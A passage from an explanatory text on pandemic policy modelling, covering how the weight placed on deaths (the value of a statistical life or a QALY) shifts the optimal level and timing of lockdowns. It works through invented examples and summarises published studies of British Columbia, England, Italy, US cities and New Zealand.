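A modeller can also accidentally change the effective weight by counting the same loss in both H and E. Suppose λ is €4 million, based on what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death. That amount already reflects the loss of whatever they would have bought with their future earnings. If the average victim would have earned another €500,000 and the modeller adds this to E, each death counts for €4.5 million.

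If the victim would have paid €100,000 of the €500,000 in taxes, other people lose that money, so it can reasonably go into E. The remaining €400,000 should not go into E, because that would be double counting.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, says people commonly mistake the value of a statistical life for the economic loss from a death. The confusion arose partly because analysts calculated such values from expected earnings when they first used them in the 1960s and 1970s. Adding lost earnings to a value calculated this way would count the whole loss twice.

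Output lost to sick leave can also be counted twice. Measured GDP already reflects this loss, so a modeller who takes E from GDP data should not also include it in the cost of an infection. Müller and colleagues count it only in the infection cost.

In a model where infected people produce less, illness increases both the loss of life and the economic loss. This isn't double counting if the first covers the danger to life and the second covers missed work. But it means the planner would have some reason to restrict activity even if the life weight were zero.

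When deaths and infections have separate weights, as in *Optimal Lockdown to Manage an Epidemic*, the two weights also need to be read together. Suppose the weights are €4 million per death and €10,000 per infection, and one infection in 200 is fatal. Restrictions that prevent one death also prevent about 200 infections, which are worth another €2 million. The planner would therefore give up to €6 million of output for each death prevented, 50% more than the weight on deaths alone.

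### Time horizon and discounting

Two planners with the same λ can choose opposite policies if one looks further ahead. Cianfanelli and colleagues kept the weight on deaths fixed and changed only the period over which the planner adds up losses. Over one year, the best policy was suppression, a lockdown strict enough to keep infections low until the end of that period. Over three years, it was mitigation, which lets the infection spread slowly until the population reaches herd immunity.

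As an invented example, suppose suppression costs €60 billion a year and prevents nearly all deaths, while mitigation costs €20 billion in total and 30,000 people die, all in the first year. Over one year, suppression costs an extra €40 billion, or €1.3 million per death prevented. Over three years, it costs an extra €160 billion, or €5.3 million per death prevented. A planner who sets λ at €4 million per death would therefore choose suppression over one year but mitigation over three.

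The one-year planner ignores what happens after the year ends. If she lifts the lockdown then and the population is still susceptible, the 30,000 deaths may just come later. Her calculation makes sense if a vaccine will be ready by then. If she expects to wait 18 months for one, suppression costs about €90 billion. The extra cost is then €2.3 million per death prevented, which is still below her limit.

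*Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies* adds up losses over an infinite horizon without discounting, so a loss counts the same however far in the future it is. With no vaccine and no end date, suppression therefore has an infinite cost, and no finite λ can justify it. If the planner instead discounts future losses at 3% a year, permanent suppression at €60 billion a year costs the equivalent of €2 trillion today, or €66 million per death prevented, which is still far above €4 million.

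A very short horizon can favour looser measures. Dutta, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Using mobility data in the design of optimal lockdown strategies*, simulated restrictions in England from May 2020, recalculating the best policy each day. With the same weights, a 20-day horizon led to looser restrictions and more hospitalisations than a 30- or 40-day one. The costs of a restriction start at once, but people infected today may not die for several weeks, so a 20-day horizon misses many of the deaths. A one-year horizon includes those deaths but leaves out much of the cost of staying in lockdown.

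For the same reason, a model may lift restrictions just before its final day, since infections caused by reopening would do most of their harm after the last day counted. Melhani and colleagues found this when they calculated a whole plan in advance. Recalculating daily largely solved the problem for them. The total loss varied by less than 0.15% between horizons of 7 and 70 days, though their model's very large weight on deaths probably helped. Dutta and colleagues add a penalty for a high reproduction number on the last day, but someone must also choose the weight of that penalty.

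Discounting matters less for losses a few months apart, but it can change λ. Suppose a planner values a healthy year of life at €200,000 and the average victim loses 20 years. Without discounting, λ is €4 million. Discounting the later years at 3% a year lowers it to about €3 million. Economic losses can also come much later, for example if school closures reduce what pupils earn as adults. At the same 3%, a euro lost 20 years from now counts as 55 cents, so a planner who discounts the victims' future years but not the pupils' future earnings biases the total against restrictions.

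## How does the weight change the shape of the total loss and move its minimum?

Take an invented country that expects 100,000 deaths from an epidemic if it imposes no restrictions. The strictest available restrictions would prevent all of them, but would cost €400 billion in lost output. In between, deaths (in thousands) and lost output (in billions of euros) follow these formulas:

H(r) = 60(1−r) + 40(1−r)²

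E(r) = 400r

Each step up in strictness reduces output by the same amount, but the early steps prevent more deaths than the later ones. This is plausible if the government first restricts the activities that spread the most infection relative to their output. Caulkins, Grass and colleagues (2021) make a similar assumption in *The optimal lockdown intensity for COVID-19*. They expect a society to forbid concerts first, then close bars and restaurants, and shut down factories only if it has to.

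If λ is in millions of euros per death, λH(r) is in billions of euros, like E(r). The last four columns of the table give the total loss, in billions of euros, at four values of λ.

| r | Deaths | Lost output | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | λ = 5 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | €0bn | 200 | 400 | 500 | 800 |
| 0.25 | 67,500 | €100bn | 235 | 370 | 437.5 | 640 |
| 0.5 | 40,000 | €200bn | 280 | 360 | 400 | 520 |
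| 0.75 | 17,500 | €300bn | 335 | 370 | 387.5 | 440 |
| 1 | 0 | €400bn | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

At €2 million per death, the total loss rises as restrictions get stricter, so the best policy is to do nothing. At €8 million, it falls as restrictions get stricter, so the strictest policy is best. Both are corner optima. At €4 million and €5 million, the curve is U-shaped and has an interior optimum, at r = 0.5 for €4 million and r = 0.75 for €5 million.

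The shape of the total loss depends on the cost of preventing one more death. Raising r from 0 to 0.01 costs €4 billion and prevents about 1,400 deaths, or €2.86 million each. Going from 0.99 to 1 costs another €4 billion but prevents only about 600, at roughly €6.67 million each. If λ is below 2.86, preventing any death costs more than the planner will pay, while above 6.67 it is worth preventing all the deaths that restrictions can prevent. For values in between, she tightens restrictions until preventing one more death would cost λ.

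### Finding the lowest point

In calculus notation, H′(r) is the rate at which deaths change as r rises (a negative number here), and E′(r) is the rate at which the economic loss changes. At the bottom of a U-shaped curve the slope of the total is zero, so

−λH′(r) = E′(r)

The left side is the value of the deaths that slightly stricter restrictions would prevent, and the right side is the output they would cost. In the example, −H′(r) is 140 − 80r and E′(r) is 400. Solving for the best level, r*, gives

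r* = 1.75 − 5/λ

The minimum is at about 0.08 when λ = 3, 0.5 when λ = 4 and 0.75 when λ = 5. It is at 0 when λ is 2.86 or lower and at 1 when λ is 6.67 or higher.

The condition also means that the trade-off curve slopes down at a rate of λ euros per death at the chosen point. In *Optimal shutdown strategies for COVID-19 with economic and mortality costs*, Barlow, Marshall and Tyson (2021) use this link to connect their two methods, minimising a total and drawing the whole curve.

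A zero slope is not enough to establish a minimum, because the top of a hump also has one. The total has to curve upwards at that point, which means that λH″ + E″ must be positive, where H″ and E″ are the rates at which the two slopes change. (Humps are one reason why the best policy can jump from mild to strict.)

To see how far the best level moves when λ changes a little, differentiate the condition with respect to λ:

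dr*/dλ = −H′ / (λH″ + E″)

In the example, this equals 5/λ². An extra €100,000 per death raises the best level by almost 0.06 near λ = 3, but by only 0.02 near λ = 5.

The denominator measures how sharply the total loss curves. Suppose a planner is at the bottom of the U and λ goes up. The deaths that stricter restrictions would prevent now count for more, so the total loss falls as restrictions tighten, and she should tighten them until the slope is zero again. The more sharply the total curves, the faster its slope changes and the less she has to tighten.

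In another country, deaths in thousands follow 90(1−r) + 10(1−r)². It too would have 100,000 deaths with no restrictions and none with the strictest, and its best level at λ = 4 is also 0.5. But its curve is much straighter, so its best level is much more sensitive to λ, rising from 0 to 1 as λ rises from 3.64 to 4.44. People who disagree about λ by less than €1 million per death could therefore favour anything from no restrictions to the strictest.

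When the curve is flat, a planner can also be far from the best level without adding much to the total loss. At λ = 4 in the original example, r = 0.25 and r = 0.75 both give a total of €370 billion, less than 3% above the minimum. But the first policy results in 50,000 more deaths than the second and €200 billion less lost output. So a small difference in total loss doesn't mean that two policies have similar consequences.

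Some models rule out a corner optimum whatever the weight. Müller and colleagues' economic cost of r/(1−r) becomes infinitely steep as r approaches 1, so the strictest level can't be best at any finite λ. Barlow and colleagues assume that the first small amount of shutdown is extremely effective, and note that this implies some shutdown is always worthwhile. An interior optimum in such a model may therefore be due more to the formula than to the epidemic.

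### Why a higher weight never calls for a milder policy

The formulas above need smooth curves. Even when the curves aren't smooth, a higher λ never lowers the best restriction level if deaths fall strictly as r rises.

Let λ₁ be the lower exchange rate and λ₂ the higher one, and let r₁ and r₂ be the best levels at those rates. Because r₁ is best at λ₁, its total there is no greater than that of r₂:

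λ₁H(r₁) + E(r₁) ≤ λ₁H(r₂) + E(r₂)

Because r₂ is best at λ₂,

λ₂H(r₂) + E(r₂) ≤ λ₂H(r₁) + E(r₁)

When we add the two inequalities, the economic losses cancel, and the rest rearranges to

(λ₂ − λ₁)(H(r₂) − H(r₁)) ≤ 0

Since λ₂ is greater than λ₁, H(r₂) can't be greater than H(r₁). If stricter levels always mean fewer deaths, r₂ must be at least as strict as r₁.

The proof assumes nothing about curvature, so it holds even if the total has several dips or there are only four policies to choose from, as in the earlier table. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, applied weighted sums to arbitrary functions over any set of options. Because the proof is so general, it gives only the direction of the change, not its size. The best level may stay where it is, rise slightly or jump.

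The inequalities also imply that the economic loss can't fall when λ rises. If r₂ had no more deaths than r₁ and a smaller economic loss, its total loss would have been smaller than r₁'s at the lower λ too.

The assumption that deaths fall as restrictions get stricter can be wrong. Suppose R0 is 3, no vaccine is coming, and the government keeps one restriction level until the first wave is over and then lifts it for good. At r = 0.45, each infected person at first infects 1.65 others. About 67% of the population catches the disease, which is just enough for herd immunity, so there is no second wave. At r = 0.8, the outbreak dies down almost at once, and nearly everyone is still susceptible when the restrictions end. If the virus then returns, about 94% catch it. The proof still guarantees that a planner who values lives more highly won't choose a level with more deaths, but she might choose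 the milder level.

### A constant shutdown in British Columbia

Barlow and colleagues drew this kind of total-cost curve for British Columbia, a Canadian province of 5.1 million people. Their restriction level is the share of the economy that the government shuts down. That share stays fixed for 610 days while the province waits for a vaccine and then gives it to everyone. The total includes lost output, medical care and the value of the lives lost. Medical care adds only about C$1,600 per infection, compared with C$33,600 for the risk of death if a life is valued at C$7 million.

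The shutdown level with the lowest total loss rises from about 5% when each death is valued at C$1 million to 13% at C$7 million. It hardly changes above C$3 million.

A shutdown of 16.4% brings the average number of people each patient infects down to 1. Beyond that point only a few hundred people die in the whole epidemic, so further tightening would prevent almost no deaths. In terms of the sensitivity formula, the curve of deaths bends sharply just before 16.4%, so changing the weight barely moves the optimum.

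That bend depends on the model's assumption that closing the first 5% of the economy cuts transmission by 55%, while closing another 8% cuts it by only 12 percentage points more. Barlow and colleagues started from the rule of thumb that 80% of an effect comes from 20% of the input, compared it with rough estimates from spring 2020, and chose a slightly less favourable curve. The model leaves out lasting damage such as business closures.

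*COVID‐19 epidemic and mitigation policies* uses an economic growth model in which welfare rises and then falls as a constant lockdown becomes stricter, whatever the other parameters, but the results depend dramatically on the weight given to mortality. This is compatible with the low sensitivity found between C$1 million and C$7 million, because the growth model's highest weight is a thousand times its lowest, whereas C$7 million is only seven times C$1 million.

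### England in 2020 and 2021

In *Optimal health and economic impact of non-pharmaceutical intervention measures*, Tildesley, Vassall and colleagues (2022) measured health losses in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or an equivalent longer time in worse health. They minimised W × QALYs lost + GDP lost, where W is the monetary value placed on one QALY. Like λ, W sets the weight on health losses, but it multiplies QALYs lost instead of deaths. They tried a range of values for W because no single one was clearly right.

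Their model divides the population into five-year age bands, since the risk of death depends so much on age. The level of control runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is about the level of early April 2020, and includes people's voluntary caution as well as the rules. To estimate the economic cost, they fitted a curve to monthly GDP at different levels of control. They fitted it once to all of 2020 and once to June–December only, because GDP was so volatile after the first lockdown.

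They then ran about 50,000 simulations of the second half of 2020, with different background levels of control and up to two short lockdowns. At £50,000 per QALY, the best background level was 0.7 with the first GDP curve and 0.8 with the second. At £20,000 the best level was lower, and at £200,000 it was only slightly higher.

Tildesley and colleagues report that increasing control from zero to 0.7 reduces the total loss by over £150 billion at £50,000 per QALY, and by over £400 billion at £100,000. The extra £250 billion comes from valuing each QALY saved at £50,000 more, so control must save about 5 million QALYs. It must also cost about £100 billion in output, or £20,000 per QALY on average. But if 0.7 is the best level at £50,000 per QALY, the last small increase to reach it costs about £50,000 for each QALY saved. A planner who would pay only £25,000 per QALY should therefore choose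 a level below 0.7, even though 0.7 would still be better than no control.

They also looked for the best way out of the lockdown that began in January 2021, at payments from £10,000 to £50,000 per QALY, assuming that either 2 million or 4 million people were vaccinated each week. At the low end of the range, with the faster programme, it was best to relax quickly and remove all measures by September 2021, although this led to a significant wave of deaths. At higher payments, the best exit was much more gradual and the peak in deaths was much lower.

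At the same payment per QALY, the best exit from restrictions was slightly slower with 2 million people vaccinated a week than with 4 million, and deaths peaked at a lower level. Faster vaccination reduces the loss from reopening early, so the planner in this model uses part of the benefit to reopen sooner rather than to prevent deaths.

The simulations assume that illness and death cause no loss of output, so looser control is always better for the economy. But Tildesley and colleagues point out that strong controls can reduce infections enough to make people less cautious, which limits the economic damage. Leaving out this effect may make the best level of control look too low. The model also leaves out harms such as lost schooling and cancelled operations, some of which would favour looser control.

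### When restrictions change over time

Most governments change their restrictions during an epidemic. If H and E are total losses over a whole schedule of restrictions, the first part of the proof still works, because it never uses r. A higher λ can't lead to more total deaths or a smaller total economic loss. But the last step requires a single scale of strictness, and schedules don't have one. A short, harsh lockdown may be stricter at its peak than a long, mild one but less strict on average. A higher weight on health may therefore change when restrictions start or how long they last without raising their average strictness.

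In the English simulations for 2020, the best policy became stricter both during and outside the short lockdowns as the payment per QALY rose, but it started the second lockdown slightly later.

*Optimal social distancing in epidemic control* (Pisaneschi, Tarani and colleagues, 2024) found larger changes in timing. It modelled one year of Covid-19 in Italy, with up to 70% of people under restrictions at any time and 70% of those people complying. Its weight Λ applies to the economic and social cost, and health has weight 1 − Λ, so a higher Λ corresponds to a lower λ. As Λ rises from about 0.37 to 0.46, the restrictions start later but are hardly any shorter, and they still go straight to full strength.

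At slightly higher economic weights, from about 0.46 to 0.49, the best schedule has a short, mild first wave of restrictions and a harsher one later. From 0.49 to 0.61, restrictions start later, and the first wave is the harsher one to make up for the delay. So a planner who cares more about the economy may impose a stricter first lockdown. Above about 0.80, it is best to impose no restrictions. The two waves appear only because the model limits hospital capacity.

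Average strictness may also stay low when a higher weight changes the kind of policy. *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies* compares mitigation and suppression with elimination in a model population of 5 million over 600 days, using costs from New Zealand. Elimination relies on strict border controls and restricts domestic activity only when an outbreak gets through.

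With an R0 of 3 and a cost of NZ$2,000 per infection, the best form of mitigation involves no restrictions. Small cuts in activity would barely change the size of the epidemic, and large ones would cost too much. Above about NZ$8,500 per infection, elimination becomes the cheapest strategy. It involves about four outbreaks, each requiring roughly a month of strict measures in 40% of the economy. Averaged over the 600 days, these measures cover only about 8% of the economy. Suppression would also keep infections very low, but at this R0 it would require cutting activity by 35% throughout.

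Elimination therefore allows long periods of normal life even though the planner puts a high value on health. Its main continuing cost is border control, at NZ$33.8 million a day. The comparison assumes that a fully effective vaccine arrives on day 600 and that there is no large outbreak to eliminate at the start. Border controls would be less effective in a country with busy land borders.

### Six American cities

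In practice, average strictness often follows the weight. Neary, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022), in *Multiscale heterogeneous optimal lockdown control for COVID-19 using geographic information*, designed lockdowns for the metropolitan areas of Phoenix, New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, Dallas-Fort Worth and Seattle. They set separate visitor limits in each district for grocery stores, restaurants, fitness centres, hotels, pharmacies and doctors' offices, and the limits could change over a 100-day period.

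They used phone-based data on visits in April 2020 to estimate demand for each type of site and travel between districts. They minimised a weighted sum of deaths and economic cost, with the cost of restricting a site proportional to how many people normally visit it. The limits also had to leave enough capacity across the city for everyone who needed to shop or see a doctor.

In Phoenix, the most detailed example, 94% of the population caught the disease within 100 days if there was no lockdown, and 1.7 million people were infected at once at the peak. With an optimised lockdown, the number infected at once levelled off at about 300,000, and total infections were 35% of the number without a lockdown.

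Neary and colleagues then varied the weight on the economic cost. As it rose, the average lockdown became less strict and more people died. For the policy with the lowest total loss, the proof rules out a decrease in deaths but doesn't guarantee a fall in average strictness, so the result on strictness is more informative. Even the result on deaths isn't guaranteed here, because their algorithm finds a policy that small adjustments can't improve, and a very different one might have a lower total loss.

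Varying the limits by place mattered as well as the weight. A lockdown with the same limits everywhere was stricter on average than one with separate limits for each district and type of site, but it led to 65% more deaths.

### When is it best to exceed hospital capacity?

Early in the pandemic, many governments aimed to "flatten the curve" by slowing infections enough for hospitals to treat everyone who needed care. In *Optimal Trade-Off Between Economic Activity and Health During an Epidemic*, Andersson, Erlanson and colleagues (2020) asked whether a planner who also values production should always keep infections within hospital capacity. They put weight λ on production and 1 − λ on health, so a higher λ means less weight on health, the opposite of its meaning here.

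In the model, everyone eventually catches the disease, and nobody recovers or dies. The planner chooses once, at the start, how fast it spreads. Slower spread makes the peak later and lower. People need care at the moment they become infected, and health suffers only when more people need care than hospitals can treat. Output falls as people become infected, and a later peak makes the fall worse because the lockdown lasts longer.

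If the planner cares only about health, every speed of spread that keeps infections within hospital capacity is equally good. If she cares only about output, the peak should come as early as possible. Andersson and colleagues prove that when both have a positive weight, the best peak is never below hospital capacity, because once every patient gets care, slowing the disease further reduces output without improving health.

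In the numerical example, 1% of the population is infected at the start, and hospitals can treat 15% of the population per unit of time. With a production weight of 0.5, the best peak comes at time 6.14, when infections are at about 19%, and infections exceed hospital capacity from time 4.86 to 7.42. With a production weight of 0.05, the best peak comes later, at time 7.66, and just reaches capacity.

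Slightly exceeding capacity does very little harm in this model because it is brief and leaves few patients untreated, while delaying the peak always reduces output. If the length of the lockdown did not affect output, there would be no reason to exceed capacity.

Andersson and colleagues say that their simplifications affect the case for reaching or exceeding capacity more than they affect the trade-off itself. When recovered people become immune, slower spread can reduce total infections, so staying well below capacity may save lives. Slower spread also gives time for a vaccine to arrive.

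In models that include recovery and death, there are good reasons to stay within hospital capacity. In Pisaneschi and colleagues' simulations, the best policy never overwhelms hospitals when the economic weight is below about 0.46. When the weight is between 0.42 and about 0.46, the best policy keeps hospitals exactly full for a time. Tildesley and colleagues tested limits of 10,000 and 20,000 hospital patients for England and found that the limits changed the best policy significantly only when the payment per QALY was low. At higher payments, the preferred timing and strength of the short lockdowns were the same with or without a limit.

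## When does a small change in the weight turn a mild policy into a strict one?

Take the invented country again, but suppose that the first restrictions save few lives. Deaths still fall from 100,000 to zero as r goes from 0 to 1, and the strictest level still costs €400 billion. In thousands of deaths and billions of euros, the formulas are now

H(r) = 100(1−r²)

E(r) = 400r

Raising r from 0 to 0.1 costs €40 billion and prevents 1,000 deaths, or €40 million per death prevented. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 also costs €40 billion but prevents 19,000 deaths, or about €2.1 million per death prevented. This can happen with a very contagious disease, because nearly everyone catches it even under mild restrictions. The last three columns of the table give the total loss in billions of euros, with λ in millions of euros per death.

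| r | Deaths | Lost output | λ = 3 | λ = 4 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | €0bn | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 93,750 | €100bn | 381 | 475 | 569 |
| 0.5 | 75,000 | €200bn | 425 | 500 | 575 |
| 0.75 | 43,750 | €300bn | 431 | 475 | 519 |
| 1 | 0 | €400bn | 400 | 400 | 400 |

At €4 million per death, the total loss is €400 billion with either no restrictions (r = 0) or the strictest ones (r = 1), and €500 billion at r = 0.5. The best level is 0 at €3.99 million per death and 1 at €4.01 million. Raising the weight by €20,000 per death therefore switches the best plan from no restrictions to the strictest ones, which prevents 100,000 deaths and adds €400 billion in economic losses.

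When the total is U-shaped, the best level moves gradually as λ rises. Here the total is hump-shaped, and its slope is zero at its peak, r = 2/λ. A planner who solved for a zero slope at λ = 4 would therefore find r = 0.5, the worst level available.

### Efficient policies that no weight selects

Every level between 0 and 1 is efficient in this example, because the government can prevent more deaths only by giving up more output, but none of these levels is best for any value of λ.

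The shape of the trade-off curve determines whether the best policy shifts gradually or jumps as λ changes. With deaths on the horizontal axis as before, points with the same total loss lie on a straight line with slope −λ, and lines closer to the corner where both losses are zero have lower totals. The planner wants the lowest line that still touches the curve. If the curve bows towards that corner, the point where they touch moves gradually along the curve as λ changes. If the curve bows away, the lowest line touches it at one of its ends, so a small change in λ can move the best policy from one end to the other.

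In the example, the curve bows above the straight line between its ends. The line passes through 75,000 deaths and €100 billion, but the policy with 75,000 deaths costs €200 billion. Everett warned that weighted sums leave gaps where a curve bows this way.

With a short list of policies, a planner can find the gaps by comparing the cost per death prevented at each step. Among the three efficient policies in the earlier table, moving from advice only to partial closures costs €1.25 million per death prevented (reading the dollars as euros), and moving from there to prompt lockdown costs €5 million. Partial closures are therefore best for any λ between the two. If partial closures cost €35 billion instead of €20 billion, the first step would cost €2.5 million per death prevented and the second only €2 million. Anyone willing to pay for the first step would also pay for the second, so the choice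 would jump from advice only to prompt lockdown at about €2.35 million per death prevented. Partial closures would still be efficient, with fewer deaths than advice only and less lost output than lockdown.

In the example with the hump, a cap of 50,000 deaths selects a policy in the gap, with r = 0.71 and €283 billion of lost output.

### A disease that keeps coming back

The formulas above are invented, but Müller and colleagues used a standard epidemic model to derive a jump. In their model, recovered people lose their immunity over time, so the disease never dies out on its own. They looked for the restriction level with the lowest cost per day once infections have settled at a steady level.

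As before, S is the share of the population that is susceptible, and restrictions multiply R0 by 1 − r. Let I be the prevalence, the share infected at any one time. Infected people recover at rate γ, and recovered people lose their immunity at rate ν. If an infection lasts 10 days on average and immunity lasts 100 days, γ is 0.1 per day and ν is 0.01 per day.

When infections are steady, each infected person infects exactly one other, so R0 × (1−r) × S = 1. It helps to write x for 1/(1−r), which gives S = x/R0. People must also recover as fast as others lose their immunity. Since the immune share is 1 − S − I, this means that γI = ν(1 − S − I). Solving for I gives

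I = ν/(γ+ν) × (1 − x/R0)

Suppose the cost of infections is a times prevalence, where a is the severity of the disease and does the work of λ. Restrictions cost r/(1−r), which equals x − 1. The total cost per day is then

a × ν/(γ+ν) × (1 − x/R0) + x − 1

This is a straight line in x. It runs from x = 1, where there are no restrictions, to x = R0, where r = 1 − 1/R0 and infections disappear. (Stricter levels would add costs without preventing anything further.) A straight line has its lowest point at one end, so the best level is either 0 or 1 − 1/R0. The line slopes up when a is small and down when a is large, and the switch comes at

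a = (γ+ν)R0/ν

With R0 at 2 and immunity lasting ten times as long as an infection, the formula gives a = 22. Without restrictions, half the population is susceptible and 1/22, about 4.5%, is infected at any time. Getting rid of the disease requires r = 0.5, which causes an economic loss of 1 unit a day. At a = 22, the health loss from infections without restrictions is also 1 unit a day.

Müller and colleagues give a switching point of 4.4 for their own example, where R0 is 2. For the formula to give 4.4, immunity would have to last just 1.2 times as long as an infection. More likely, 4.4 is 22 divided by 5. In their main simulations, the infection cost rises about five times as fast as prevalence once hospitals are full, which would lower the switching point by the same factor.

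A more contagious disease has a higher switching point. If R0 is 3 instead of 2, the formula gives 33, because the government has to cut transmission by two thirds to get rid of the disease, which costs 2 units a day. So a planner who would suppress the less contagious disease might do nothing about the more contagious one, even if each infection is just as harmful.

The straight line also makes this jump gentler than the one in the invented country. At exactly a = 22, every level from 0 to 0.5 has the same total, and when a is slightly higher or lower, the levels in between are only slightly worse than the best one. A government that chose r = 0.25 would lose little by its own measure, whereas in the invented country a halfway policy is much worse than either end.

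### When the jump shrinks or disappears

In *Taking appropriate protective measures during pandemics*, a statement from the Max Planck institute MPI-DS, group leader Viola Priesemann says the best choice in the model is no containment for mild diseases and a high level of containment once a disease reaches a certain severity. How abrupt the change is depends on the shapes of the two cost curves.

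Müller and colleagues prove that the best level is always 0 or 1 − 1/R0 under two conditions. The cost of infections must rise no faster than in proportion to prevalence, and the cost of restrictions must not accelerate too quickly as they tighten. The second condition means that the slope of the restriction cost times (1−r)² must never increase between r = 0 and r = 1 − 1/R0. When plotted against x, neither cost curve can bend upwards, so the total can be a straight line or a hump but not a U.

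A cost of r/(1−r) only just meets the condition, and some common alternatives don't meet it. If restrictions cost r² instead, the first steps cost almost nothing. With R0 at 2 and losses from infection still proportional to prevalence, the best level of restriction then rises gradually from 0 to 0.25 as the disease becomes more severe, and then jumps to 0.5. This jump is half as large as the one under r/(1−r) for the same disease.

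If infection costs rise with the square of prevalence and restrictions cost r/(1−r) as before, the best level of restriction changes smoothly, without a jump. It stays at 0 until severity reaches some threshold, then rises towards 1 − 1/R0 but never reaches it, because the last few infections add almost nothing to the total cost. Müller and colleagues also found a smooth change when they combined squared infection costs with a restriction cost that climbs much faster at low levels.

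Hospital capacity has a more limited effect. Suppose each infection does five times as much harm once prevalence exceeds 0.1% of the population, because hospitals are full. A third policy can then be best, which is to let the disease circulate but hold prevalence at 0.1%. With R0 at 2 and immunity lasting ten times as long as an infection, doing nothing is best below a = 4.4, holding prevalence at the threshold is best between 4.4 and 22, and getting rid of the disease is best above 22.

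Holding prevalence at 0.1% is hardly milder than suppression, because it requires r = 0.494, compared with 0.5 to eliminate the disease. At a = 4.4, the restriction level therefore still jumps almost to 0.5, and prevalence falls from 4.5% to 0.1%. Müller and colleagues use a smoother hospital cost in their main simulations, where prevalence falls abruptly to about 0.3% and then gradually towards zero.

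They set a at 10 to represent a disease like Covid-19 before people had immunity, partly because this keeps infections below the hospital threshold. The figure isn't an estimate of how much people value avoiding infection, a judgement they leave to society and politics. They note that differences in age, risk or contacts could make the jump less abrupt or confine it to some groups. The derivation compares steady levels, so it doesn't directly apply when a vaccine is a year or two away.

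### Mitigation or elimination in New Zealand

When a vaccine is on the way, the choice is often between different kinds of strategy. In the New Zealand model described earlier, from *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies* by Michael Plank and colleagues, for any R0 above 1.5 the cheapest strategy switches from mitigation to suppression or elimination once the cost assigned to each infection reaches roughly NZ$8,500.

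The switch is abrupt because the total cost of mitigation rises steeply with the cost of an infection, since most people catch the disease, while the total cost of elimination barely changes, since hardly anyone does. The model's formulas imply that elimination costs about NZ$6,900 per person at an R0 of 3, with about NZ$4,100 for border control and NZ$2,800 for ending outbreaks.

Plank and colleagues estimate that an infection in 2020 cost between NZ$6,500 and NZ$12,000. Within that range, the cheaper policy changes from mitigation to elimination. At the low end, an epidemic with no restrictions would infect about 94% of people and cost about NZ$6,100 per person, so mitigation is cheaper than elimination by at least NZ$800 per person. At the high end, even a perfectly managed epidemic would have to infect two thirds of the population to reach herd immunity. Those infections alone would cost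 NZ$8,000 per person, so elimination is cheaper by at least NZ$1,100 per person.

They arrived at the range in two ways, one of which was to add up the cost of deaths, hospital stays and missed work, as in the table.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Infections that are fatal | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Years of life lost per death, before adjustment | 12 | 14 |
| Cost of deaths, per infection | NZ$5,663 | NZ$11,326 |
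| Cost of hospital care, per infection | NZ$192 | NZ$324 |
| Cost of missed work, per infection | NZ$644 | NZ$751 |
| Total per infection | NZ$6,499 | NZ$12,401 |

The adjustment reduces the years lost by 28% because many of those who died were already ill. A year of healthy life is worth about NZ$94,000 in both columns.

The other method estimated the cost of an infection from people's behaviour. During an outbreak in South Korea in early 2020, employment in the worst-hit region fell by 2 to 3% for every extra infection per 1,000 people. If that fall reflects what people would give up to avoid infection, and New Zealanders would have reacted the same way, an infection costs between NZ$7,000 and NZ$11,000. The agreement between the methods is somewhat reassuring, but people deciding whether to go to work may ignore the risk to others, and a planner should count that risk.

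The spread in the table comes almost entirely from the fatality rate and the years lost per death, and none of it comes from disagreement about the value of life. With the low estimates, elimination becomes the cheaper strategy when a healthy year is worth more than about NZ$127,000. With the high estimates, the threshold is about NZ$61,000. A planner who was sure that a healthy year was worth NZ$94,000 would still not know which strategy was cheaper.

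The vaccine's arrival date matters too. Elimination costs about NZ$11.50 per person per day for as long as it lasts, whereas the cost of mitigation stops rising when the epidemic ends. A 100-day delay therefore adds about NZ$1,150 per person to the cost of elimination and nothing to the cost of mitigation.

Plank and colleagues also point out two omissions. One is the cost of eliminating a large first outbreak. New Zealand spent 49 days under national stay-at-home orders in 2020. At the daily costs they use for the two strictest alert levels, that adds NZ$1,100 to NZ$1,900 per person, which would raise the switching point by more than NZ$1,000 per infection. The other is the harm from overwhelmed hospitals, which would lower the switching point by making mitigation more expensive.

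### Two lockdowns with the same total

In some models, two very different lockdowns tie for best at a particular weight. *How long should the COVID-19 lockdown continue?* (Caulkins, Grass and colleagues, 2020) models a planner who chooses only when a single full lockdown starts and ends, with a vaccine arriving after a year. All losses are measured in days of normal national output. With each death valued at 21,716 days of output per person, or almost 60 times annual GDP per person, a lockdown of six weeks and one of more than nine months tie for the lowest total loss.

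| | Short lockdown | Long lockdown | No lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Day 53 to day 96 | Day 4 to day 290 | None |
| Value of lives lost | 206.8 | 38.0 | 269.9 |
| Output lost before the vaccine | 31.9 | 177.9 | 4.1 |
| Output lost afterwards | 5.9 | 28.7 | 1.2 |
| Total | 244.6 | 244.6 | 275.2 |

Dividing the value of lives lost by the value assigned to each death gives about 9,500 deaths per million people under the short lockdown and 1,750 under the long one. In a country of 10 million, the two tied policies differ by about 78,000 deaths and 169 days of national output.

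The short lockdown flattens the curve so that fewer patients need intensive care when none is available. The long one holds infections down until shortly before the vaccine arrives. Medium-length lockdowns do worse because they impose much of the economic cost and then let the epidemic return. Economists call the point where the short and long lockdowns are equally good a Skiba point.

The short and long lockdowns have equal total losses at only one value of a death, but their totals stay close over a range of values. If the value rises 10% above that point and the lockdown dates stay the same, the short lockdown's total loss is about 7% higher than the long one's. Published values range from 10 to 150 times annual GDP per person, and across that range the best policy in this model changes from no lockdown to an immediate one that lasts almost until the vaccine arrives.

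A change in the start date can have the same effect as a change in the weight. If the lockdown begins on day 44, ending it on day 87 and ending it on day 222 are equally good. The longer lockdown is best if it begins slightly earlier, and the shorter one is best if it begins slightly later. The Austrian Academy of Sciences (OeAW) highlights this result on its project page and describes the effect of a few days' delay on the best length as huge.

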